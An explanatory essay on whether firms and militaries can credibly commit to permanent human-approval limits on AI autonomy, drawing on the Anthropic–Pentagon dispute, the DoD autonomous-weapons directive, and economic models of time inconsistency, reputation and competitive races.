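# Can organizations credibly commit to permanent limits on AI autonomy under competition?

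## What a permanent limit on AI autonomy is

A limit on AI autonomy is a standing rule that an AI system may not take a specified kind of action without a human decision. Some companies, regulators and states have such rules for firing weapons, launching a nuclear strike, or more ordinary matters such as refusing a medical claim. Each rule puts the organization that keeps it at a disadvantage, because people are slower and more expensive than software, and the disadvantage grows as the software improves and as rivals drop their own limits. The question is whether an organization can promise to keep such a rule permanently and give outsiders reason to believe the promise.

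The American AI company Anthropic included one such limit in its terms for supplying its model Claude to the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War). The terms barred "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the military could not let Claude choose and attack human targets on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the military used the model. The limit therefore depended on the department's promise and on Anthropic's refusal to sell without it.

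### Grades of human involvement

Militaries distinguish three grades of weapon autonomy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets once someone has activated it, and no operator intervenes.

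The same grades apply to civilian work. A health insurer, for example, could use software that finds grounds for refusing a claim. With human approval, the software proposes the refusal and waits until a doctor accepts it. Alternatively, the software could send the refusal unless a clerk objects within an hour. With full automation, the software selects and carries out the refusal with no human decision on it. A limit on autonomy, as defined above, permits only the version with the doctor, because the version with the clerk can send a refusal that no human has decided on.

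In practice, the line between autonomous and human-approved actions is unclear, partly because a person can approve a group of actions at once. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. Under the Pentagon's definitions, it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one or need a new human decision to do so.

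The grade depends on how people use a system as well as on its hardware. The American arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can fly a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which means a human was in the loop in the field. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in "the choice to let it do so". This makes a lasting limit harder to secure, because if the machine can already act alone, lifting the limit may take only an order or a changed setting, which an outsider will have trouble detecting.

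### What makes an action high-stakes

Few people want a human to approve every AI action. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises firms that use AI agents to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before "high-stakes or irreversible actions". An action's stakes depend partly on how much harm follows if it is wrong. Whether that harm can be undone is a separate question. A patient may win an appeal against a refused medical claim, which can reverse the harm unless the illness has worsened in the meantime, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

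Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can step in between the decision and its effect. People most want control over actions that are fast and irreversible, but there may be no time to ask them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, allows for such cases. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people.

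### Promises, rules and permanence

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. If G is the gain from breaking the promise and C is the cost, the promise is credible while C exceeds G, and a permanent promise needs C to exceed G at every future date. Suppose the insurer would save $10 million a year by dropping its doctors but would then owe its partner hospitals $15 million a year in damages. The hospitals can believe its promise to keep the doctors. If the number of claims then doubles, the saving rises to $20 million and the damages are no longer enough to deter the insurer. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best for the planner when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The damages clause is a commitment device,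 an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breaking the promise or makes it costly, but the damages were set too low to keep the promise credible after claims doubled.

The Pentagon's directive is a rule that the department set for itself rather than a promise to others. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up the senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive for "urgent military need". The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite the directive but must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, which gives critics a chance to object but no veto. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary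 to ask how the department would contain the risks if the revision sped up fielding or cut back testing.

A permanent limit has no end date and does not lapse if nobody renews it. It has no escape clause, meaning a stated condition under which the holder may suspend or loosen the rule. It also binds the holder whether or not rivals follow the same limit, unlike a competitor-contingent commitment, which binds only while they do.

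By that standard, the best-known recent limits are not permanent. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defended the ban on fully autonomous weapons on the ground that today's AI systems are too unreliable and proper guardrails do not yet exist, but added that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defense. Unreliability justifies a limit only until the systems become reliable. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in those laws and policies as they stood at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded that the published wording appears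 not to do so. If they are right, loosening the policy would also loosen the limit.

Conditions can also tighten a rule. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has a given dangerous capability must delay release until certain protections are in place. Such commitments become stricter as AI advances, unlike limits based on AI's unreliability, which loosen.

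### Four ways a limit ends

Suppose the insurer has announced that its software will never refuse a claim without a doctor's decision. That limit could end in any of these ways:

- Repeal: the insurer announces that from January the software may refuse claims by itself.
- Breach: the rule stays on the books, but during a backlog the insurer lets the software refuse 4,000 claims that no doctor has seen.
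- Redefinition: the insurer keeps the rule and reclassifies refusals for missing paperwork as "administrative closures", which need no doctor.
- Nominal compliance: a doctor still signs every refusal, one every two seconds, without opening the files.

Redefining a limit is harder to notice than repealing or breaching it, because the limit keeps its name. Repeal is public, and a breach leaves a rule that a court or journalist can compare with the conduct. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has kept its number and title since 2012, but its contents have changed. The 2012 text exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defended crewed bases and crewed platforms, so long as they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 text keeps that condition but extends the exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The change is modest and perhaps sensible,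 but a reader who knew only the title would miss it.

Vague wording makes a limit easier to redefine. In June 2026 a defense official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses the weapon, but not manual human control of it. Both descriptions can pass as true if "in the loop" is defined broadly enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the later directive kept the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator", a change that matters only if an operator could be something other than a person.

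Under nominal compliance, people still give the required approval, but it no longer affects what the organization does. This can happen unintentionally, even with a conscientious reviewer, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight for that reason. Haste can have the same effect. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over military AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

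### Why organizations come under pressure to lift limits

Labor is the most obvious cost. If the insurer's software proposes a million refusals a year and a doctor spends six minutes on each, the rule takes 100,000 hours of doctors' time. At $100 an hour, that is the $10 million from the earlier example. Cheaper software doesn't reduce this cost, but it makes the doctors a larger share of the total bill and so more tempting to cut.

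Speed adds to the pressure because human review becomes the slowest step. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a military example. A commander who takes ten minutes to review each option loses most of the time the tool saved.

A limit on AI autonomy that an organization could otherwise tolerate becomes a competitive disadvantage when its rivals automate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI systems that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems with humans in the loop. This is a forecast, and the size of the advantage will vary by task. Governments already plan for it, though. According to the Congressional Research Service, American defense officials have said that the United States "may be compelled" to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors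 do.

Customers can apply the pressure directly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the defense secretary ordered in January 2026 that every departmental contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", and later told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Anthropic kept its limit. A federal appeals court has since upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department's interest in autonomy has meanwhile grown. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a military command devoted to it.

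Growing evidence that machines make fewer errors than people puts a different kind of pressure on a limit, because it may be a good reason to lift it. Suppose 4% of doctors' decisions to refuse treatment are wrong, compared with 1% of software's. Over a million refusals a year, a rule that doctors must make these decisions would then wrongly deny treatment to 30,000 more patients. The US government made a similar case for weapons in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, arguing that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The paper describes what such functions can do, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison in combat. Averages can also mislead, since a single software fault may repeat across every similar case, while doctors tend to make different mistakes.

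The end of a limit is not always a failure. A revision is justified when the reason for the limit no longer holds, good evidence supports that judgment, and the people with authority over the rule change it openly. Erosion occurs when an organization weakens or drops a limit because keeping it has become expensive or inconvenient, even though the reason for it still holds. Repeal can be either justified revision or erosion. Redefinition and nominal compliance are more suspect, because they let an organization drop a limit without anyone having to defend the decision.

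Whether better technology removes the case for a limit depends on why the limit was adopted. Better machines can resolve a worry about accuracy, but not the objection that someone must be accountable for a killing. That objection is among the concerns that have led about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A commitment device strong enough to prevent a limit from eroding will also block justified revision, and Hammond and colleagues count rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of being able to commit.

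### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on permanent limits is indirect, because no one can observe permanence and AI systems capable enough to make these limits a serious sacrifice are only a few years old. Economic theory and game theory can show when a planner will keep a rule, or when rivals will keep one together, but they take the payoffs as given, and for AI those payoffs are mostly guesses. Legal analysis can identify who has the power to undo a contract, charter or statute, but not whether they will want to. Some historical rules lasted for decades and others broke, though in fields where the forbidden option did not become cheaper and better every few months. Company records, statutes and treaties preserve the wording of promises and the dates on which it changed, but seldom the motive. A case study such as Anthropic's provides more evidence of motive, but only for one company under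 one administration. Experiments and usage data, unlike documents, can show whether human approval still alters decisions, but they follow people for only hours or months. A limit could do well on one of these tests and fail another. For example, a statute might make a limit almost impossible to repeal, while the reviewers it requires approve everything they see.

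## Economic theory on why a good rule is dropped later

Economists first studied broken plans in the case of one person acting alone. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the years ahead and can reconsider later. Even if nothing unexpected happens, that person will generally depart from the plan because of how people discount, or give less weight to, later benefits.

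A firm's managers might value a dollar today in full, a dollar one year away at 50 cents and a dollar two years away at 40 cents. In 2026 they consider keeping a human approval rule through 2027, which would mean giving up $10 million in savings that year and gaining $15 million in extra business in 2028. They value the savings at $5 million and the business at $6 million, so they promise to keep the rule. In 2027 they value the savings at the full $10 million and the business, now a year away, at $7.5 million. They drop the rule, even though their forecasts of both amounts were correct.

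Strotz proved that discounting avoids such reversals only if each year's weight is a constant fraction of the previous year's. That fraction, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If it is 0.8, next year's gains count for 0.8 as much as today's, and gains the year after count for 0.64 as much.

According to Strotz, people who know they will abandon their plans can either precommit, by binding themselves in advance, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz thought precommitment would be more common if the future were certain. Because it is not, people will also pay to keep their options open.

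### Why a steady planner also abandons a plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can arise even when the planner's discounting is sound, because other people act on what they expect the planner to do. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses exist there, it is worth building dams to protect them. A government can announce that it will never build the dams, but builders know it will protect the houses once they exist. They build anyway, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees.

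Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public benefits if anyone may copy it. A government that chose the best policy for each invention at that point would therefore protect none of them, and inventors would stop investing.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the planner picks the best action in each period, given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same method. A consistent policy can leave everyone worse off than a rule fixed in advance, because nothing makes tomorrow's planner consider how expectations of tomorrow's choice affect what people do today. This problem arises even though their planner takes the whole future into account. It also doesn't depend on conflict within society, since it arises even among households with identical tastes, as Stokey (2003) noted in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

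A limit on AI autonomy can fail in the way that patents would. Suppose a hospital group chooses a billing firm because a human there approves every high-stakes action, and then spends a year moving its records to the firm's system. The firm has now won the customer, and leaving is expensive, so the firm gains by dropping its promise. A hospital group that foresees this will not sign, even if the firm meant what it said.

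### The inflation case

Kydland and Prescott's main example was one in which unemployment falls below its usual, or "natural", rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. The relationship is u = u* + λ(πᵉ − π), where u is unemployment, u* the natural rate, π inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected and λ a positive constant. A central bank that wants lower unemployment therefore has a reason to push inflation above what people expected.

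Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the problem a form simple enough to solve by hand. The cost to society in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit from surprise inflation. Let a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent.

The bank chooses π after people have formed their expectations. One more point of inflation adds aπ to the harm and b to the benefit, so the bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a = 4%. People can do this calculation too, so they expect 4%. The inflation then surprises no one, so society suffers the harm of 4% inflation with no gain in employment.

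If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero. But once they expected zero, the bank could do even better by choosing 4%.

| Situation | Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank surprises people who trusted the rule | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| Bank keeps a binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Bank decides freely and people know it | 4% | 4% | 8 |

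Surprise inflation gives the best outcome, but the bank cannot produce it regularly because people learn to expect it. The temptation to try it also makes the bank's promise of zero inflation hard to believe, which pushes society toward the worst row of the table.

Barro and Gordon then asked whether fear of losing its reputation could make the bank keep its promise without a binding rule. In their model, people who catch the bank cheating expect 4% inflation for one period and then trust it again. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period, but the later loss counts for less. The bank would therefore cheat, so people do not believe the promise. They will believe a promise of low but positive inflation. The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. This is about 1.3% when δ is 0.5 and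 0.2% when δ is 0.9.

An organization that cannot credibly promise human approval for every action might still be able to promise it for a narrower set. Barro and Gordon's model also suggests that such promises are weakest in wartime. They expected high inflation then because governments value revenue highly and discount the future heavily. A military limit on autonomy faces a similar strain, since war makes speed more valuable when later reputation counts least.

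### A worked example: the trust premium

The same terms can describe a firm's promise to keep human approval. Let P be the trust premium, the extra amount the firm earns each year, after paying its reviewers, while customers believe that a human approves every high-stakes action. Let S be the amount the firm would save each year through full automation. Both are in millions of dollars.

While the firm keeps its promise, it earns P a year. If it secretly automates, it earns P + S for one year, until customers find out, and S each year after that. With discount factor δ, the two courses are worth:

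- Keeping the promise: P + δP + δ²P + … = P/(1 − δ)
- Breaking it: P + S + δS + δ²S + … = P + S/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when P/(1 − δ) ≥ P + S/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives P ≥ P − δP + S, which simplifies to

δ ≥ S/P

With P = 6 and S = 4, the firm keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least 0.67. If better software raises S to 5, the threshold rises to 0.83. At S = 6 the threshold is 1, and no firm keeps the promise, because every firm discounts the future.

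A small rise in S can make breaking a promise worth more than keeping it. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 26 when S = 4. When S = 5, keeping it is still worth 30 but breaking it is worth 31, even though the firm's values and customers have not changed.

As S rises, this firm would break its promise secretly before it would repeal the rule openly. Open repeal gives up P to gain S, so it is profitable only when S exceeds 6. Secret automation is profitable once S exceeds 4.8, because the firm collects the premium for one more year. When S is between 4.8 and 6, the firm would earn more by keeping human approval permanently than by automating permanently, provided customers believed its promise. But customers who know these numbers stop paying the premium once S exceeds 4.8, so the firm automates and saves less than the premium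 it lost.

An important assumption here is that customers find out about a breach after one year. If a breach stays hidden for k years, the firm collects P + S for k years and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ S/P. The table gives the discount factor the firm needs when P = 6.

| Yearly saving S | Customers find out after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
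| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 6 | No firm keeps the promise | No firm keeps the promise | No firm keeps the promise |

Nominal compliance is especially dangerous because a firm whose reviewers sign everything without reading it can save much of what full automation would save, and customers may take years to notice.

The promise is also weaker if customers eventually come back, which the example assumes they never do. If they stay away for only one year, as in Barro and Gordon's model, the firm gains S now and loses P − S next year, so it keeps the promise only if δ ≥ S/(P − S). With P = 6, no firm keeps it once S reaches 3. Barro and Gordon found that punishments of different lengths could each support a different outcome, and they had no satisfactory way to predict which would occur.

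### When everyone can see the end coming

So far S has stayed constant, but automation is getting cheaper. Suppose everyone expects S to be 3 this year and to rise by 0.5 a year while P stays at 6. In year 8, S will be 6.5 and automation will pay better than trust. S is now only half of P, so a patient firm might seem safe for several years.

If everyone reasons backward from the end, trust fails now, seven years before S overtakes P. In year 8 the firm will automate whatever happened before. Customers know this and will pay no premium that year. In year 7, then, the firm has no future premium to protect. It would automate if customers trusted it, so they will not pay in year 7 either. The same argument applies to year 6 and each earlier year, back to the present.

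Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It works only if everyone knows when S will overtake P, or at least a year by which it surely will have. Suppose instead that S has a fixed chance h each year of jumping above P for good, and that customers see the jump when it happens. Until then, the firm always has some future premium to protect, and it keeps its promise if δ(1 − h) ≥ S/P. With a discount factor of 0.9 and P = 6, the firm keeps its promise for h up to about 26% when S is 4, but only up to about 7% when S is 5. Uncertainty about the date can therefore sustain a promise that would fail if the date were publicly forecast, though the promise is still temporary.

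### How reputation can delay the collapse

The economist Reinhard Selten used backward induction to analyze a chain store that faces one possible rival in each of a series of towns. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the chain more than sharing the town. The chain therefore has no reason to fight in the last town, and so none in the town before that, and so on back to the first. Every rival enters and the chain never fights. Many economists found this conclusion hard to accept, because common sense suggests that the chain would fight early rivals to frighten off later ones.

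Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain benefits from fighting. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage every later rival to enter. In their worked case, a rival that enters gains half a unit if the chain gives way and loses half a unit if it fights. If rivals start with a 10% belief that the chain benefits from fighting, they stay out until only three towns remain. A one-in-a-thousand belief keeps them out while more than ten towns remain.

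Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, rivals suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever the profit. They point out that Selten's backward reasoning works only if everyone knows the firm's incentives and knows that everyone else knows them. They also found that a firm will pay more to protect its reputation when it has longer to use it and discounts the future less, and that it gives way as the time left to use it runs out.

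Customers of the firm that promises human approval are in a similar position to the rivals, because they may suspect that its directors would keep humans in charge even at a loss. A firm that cares only about money then has a reason to act as if it had such directors, since one discovered breach would end the premium. Trust can last for years this way, even though everyone knows roughly when S will overtake P.

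A good record can therefore be poor evidence of what a firm will do later. In the early part of Kreps and Wilson's game, both kinds of chain would fight, so rivals would learn nothing from a fight about which kind they face. Similarly, a firm that kept human approval for ten years while the saving was small has shown little about what it will do when the saving is large. Customers learn more from what the firm does in a year when keeping the promise is expensive.

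### Rigid rules and the alternatives

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that people would easily notice any departure. They suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass changes that take effect only after two years. In the trust example, a public delay gives customers time to stop paying the premium before the firm automates. The firm therefore loses the extra year of premium, and it repeals the rule only when S exceeds P, rather than breaking it once S exceeds δP. The delay does not prevent the firm from breaking the rule secretly.

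The argument against a rigid rule is that nobody can foresee every situation in which it will apply. For example, a rule that software may not refuse a medical claim without a doctor's review could leave patients waiting for weeks in an epidemic, when even a refusal would let them appeal or seek treatment elsewhere. Economists have proposed several ways to keep some of the benefit of commitment with less of this harm.

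One remedy is to give the decision to someone who values the rule more than the organization does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the earlier inflation example, a banker who gives the harm from inflation twice its true weight chooses 2% instead of 4%, and the loss to society falls from 8 to 2. But such a banker does too little to protect employment after a large shock, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative central banks*, calculated from Rogoff's model that the banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, though less so in countries where output is volatile.

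A firm could similarly hand control of human approval to an overseer who counts each year of full automation as a loss of $2 million. The overseer treats a saving of S as if it were S − 2, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (S − 2)/P. At S = 6 and P = 6, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.67, and a promise that no firm would have kept becomes credible. However, the overseer would not openly repeal the rule until S passed 8, although the firm would earn more by repealing it once S passed 6. The firm must also be unable to dismiss the overseer easily, or customers will doubt that the appointment will last.

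Economists disagree about whether the delegate's character matters if the instructions are good enough. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues for giving an ordinary central banker a lower inflation target. In its simplest case, where effects on unemployment do not last, this removes the excess inflation and avoids the extra swings in output that Rogoff's banker would cause. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, replied that a stricter banker can still help when the instructions cannot cover every circumstance. That assumption seems more realistic for AI, because nobody can list in advance everything future systems will be able to do.

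Another approach keeps the rule but lets the organization suspend it if it accepts a penalty. Susanne Lohmann proposed this for central banks in 1992, in a model where the government can override a strict central banker but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. The government leaves the banker alone in ordinary times. When a very large shock comes, the banker gives the government enough of what it wants to avoid an override.

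Such an escape clause might require the firm to pay its customers $10 million for any year in which it suspends human approval. If suspension normally saves $4 million but would save $20 million in a crisis, the firm will suspend approval only in a crisis. As with the insurer's damages clause, the payment has to stay above the normal saving as that saving grows, or the firm will pay it and suspend approval every year.

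In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank can create surprise inflation in emergencies without raising the inflation people normally expect only if it keeps inflation unexpectedly low at other times, even though this hurts. Similarly, a firm that wants customers to accept emergency suspensions of human approval may have to keep requiring approval in quiet periods when it seems pointless.

An escape clause works best when outsiders can tell whether an emergency is real. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied the case where they can't. Their model concerns a person who is tempted to spend too much but sometimes has a genuine need to spend. If a rule allows more spending whenever the need is great, the person has a reason to claim a great need every time. Under certain conditions on how likely the different levels of need are,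 the best rule is a minimum amount of saving with no exceptions. The person can choose freely above that minimum. Some people with a real need will suffer, but looser rules would do more harm by letting people give in to temptation.

For AI, this favors a simple boundary over judging case by case whether automation is justified. A firm might let software decide any claim under $5,000 and require a doctor to decide the rest. Customers can check the amount of a claim more easily than they can check the firm's judgment that its software was ready. Work on monetary policy reached a similar answer, a cap on inflation. It also found that the central bank should have less freedom as its temptation to inflate grows relative to the value of its private information. As automation gets cheaper, a firm will usually ask for a higher boundary. A larger saving is by itself a reason to refuse, though good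 evidence that the software has improved may justify the change.

The model assumes that someone can enforce the limit. It identifies the best limit to set if the person cannot later remove it, so it is more useful for designing a limit than for judging whether one will last.

### The missing numbers and the missing planner

The conclusion of the trust example depends on the ratio of S to P, and neither is easy to measure. With S = 4, a firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.33 if the premium is 12 and at least 0.67 if it is 6. If the premium is 3, no firm keeps the promise. A firm can estimate its wage savings fairly well, but it must also guess how many errors the software will make and what they will cost. The premium is harder to estimate because customers choose a supplier for many reasons. For an army, P may be the confidence of its allies or soldiers, which has no price.

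P can also change. Customers might stop paying for human approval because they have good evidence that the software is safer, which would justify revising the rule, or because every supplier has automated and they no longer have a choice, which would be erosion. Both appear in the formula as a fall in P. Rivals can change S too, since a firm that loses sales by being slow gains more from automating, so the decision becomes a game between firms.

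The other large assumption is that the organization acts as one planner with one discount factor. Strotz doubted this even for individuals, writing that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". The assumption is harder to defend for organizations, because the people in charge leave. If a chief executive has an annual discount factor of 0.9, a 20% chance of leaving each year and no concern for what happens afterward, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The chief executive would then keep the promise at S = 4, where the threshold is 0.67, but break it at S = 5, where the threshold is 0.83.

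*Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) offers a reason why short-lived owners might still protect a reputation. Suppose each owner buys the firm's name, runs the business for one period and sells the name to the next owner. Honoring customers' trust earns 1 and abusing it earns 2, but nobody will buy the name after an owner has abused that trust. An owner therefore does better by honoring trust whenever the name sells for more than 1. Shares can give executives a similar interest in what happens after they leave. But this works only if buyers can see the abuse, and an executive who hides a breach until after selling gains from both the breach and the sale.

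Within a firm, the saving and the premium may also belong to different people. A division manager whose bonus depends on costs gains from S, while the loss of P falls on the whole company years later. Barro and Gordon suggested treating policymakers as shifting interest groups that inflation affects in different ways, but did not develop the idea. Even if a firm as a whole is patient enough to keep its promise, a manager who will leave before P is lost could still break it.

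## Game theory on whether competitors can hold a limit together

A firm's gain from dropping human approval depends partly on whether its rivals have dropped it too. Suppose two insurers, A and B, both require a doctor to approve every refusal of a medical claim. Every year, each insurer decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep this limit or let software refuse claims by itself. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars.

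| | B keeps the limit | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A automates | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If competitor B keeps the limit, competitor A earns 5 by automating and 3 by keeping it. If B automates, A earns 1 by automating and 0 by keeping the limit. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both automate and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises beforehand does not help, because each can still earn 5 instead of 3 by automating while the other keeps its promise.

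### When the same firms meet every year

The result can change if the insurers expect to compete for many years. Suppose each keeps the limit as long as the other does, and automates permanently once it learns of a breach. With discount factor δ, A's two options are worth:

- Keeping the limit: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Breaking it: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The threat is believable because an insurer that expects its rival to automate earns more by automating too. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if each insurer expects the other to automate every year, both will. The arrangement would also fail if the final year were publicly known, by the same backward reasoning that undid the single firm's promise.

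If a breach stays hidden for k years, the insurer that breaks the limit earns 5 in each of those years and 1 a year afterward. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 1/2

The insurers need a discount factor of 0.71 if detection takes two years and 0.84 if it takes four. This assumes that the loyal insurer cannot tell from its own fall in profit that the other has broken the limit. Real firms lose business for many reasons, so a bad year would suggest a breach but not prove it.

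Better software raises the threshold further. If an insurer earns T by automating alone and M when they all automate together, the condition is δᵏ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − M). With detection after one year, raising T from 5 to 9 while M stays at 1 raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75. Raising M from 1 to 2 while T stays at 5 raises it to 0.67, because the punishment for a breach is milder. Once M reaches 3, the insurers gain nothing by keeping the limit together, and the threat to automate no longer deters anyone.

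In repeated play, A deters B by threatening to drop its own limit. If A has promised to keep its limit permanently, whatever B does, B can automate and earn 5 every year. Repeated play therefore supports limits conditional on competitors' behavior, which some AI companies have written into their policies, better than it supports unconditional ones. If A's limit is unconditional, something else has to deter B, such as a penalty or a danger to B itself.

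### When a breach endangers everyone

Now suppose that automation by either firm creates a risk of disaster that lowers each firm's expected payoff by 3, and that this risk is no greater if both automate.

| | B keeps the limit | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A loses 3, B earns 2 |
| A automates | A earns 2, B loses 3 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

If A expects B to keep the limit, A now does better by keeping it too, even in a single year. But if A expects B to automate, A loses 3 by keeping the limit and only 2 by automating. The insurers can settle into both keeping the limit or both automating, depending on what each expects the other to do.

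Several works on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, conclude that restraint by one side is futile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the harm from a catastrophe falls on everyone and so cancels out of each competitor's decision to race. In the insurers' game, this is true only when B is going to automate anyway, because if B would keep the limit, A's restraint prevents the disaster.

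*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the pessimistic conclusion by a different route. Its model measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The measure excludes the danger of the technology itself, on the grounds that defeat by an opponent is a more immediate prospect than a loss of control over AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that the usual case for racing amounts to a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

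Some company leaders describe their position as closer to the shared-disaster game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said they favored a pause if every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

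### How many rivals, and who moves first

An early and widely cited model of AI races is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team starts with some capability and gives up part of it for safety, which slows the team down. The fastest team wins, and its safety determines the chance of a disaster that wipes out the technology's value. A team with a capability of 8 that gives up 5 for safety would lose to a team with a capability of 6 that gives up 2. The stronger team therefore has a reason to cut its safety, which gives the weaker team a reason to cut its own. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team would dislike a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Each team chooses only once, so no team can observe a rival's restraint and respond to it.

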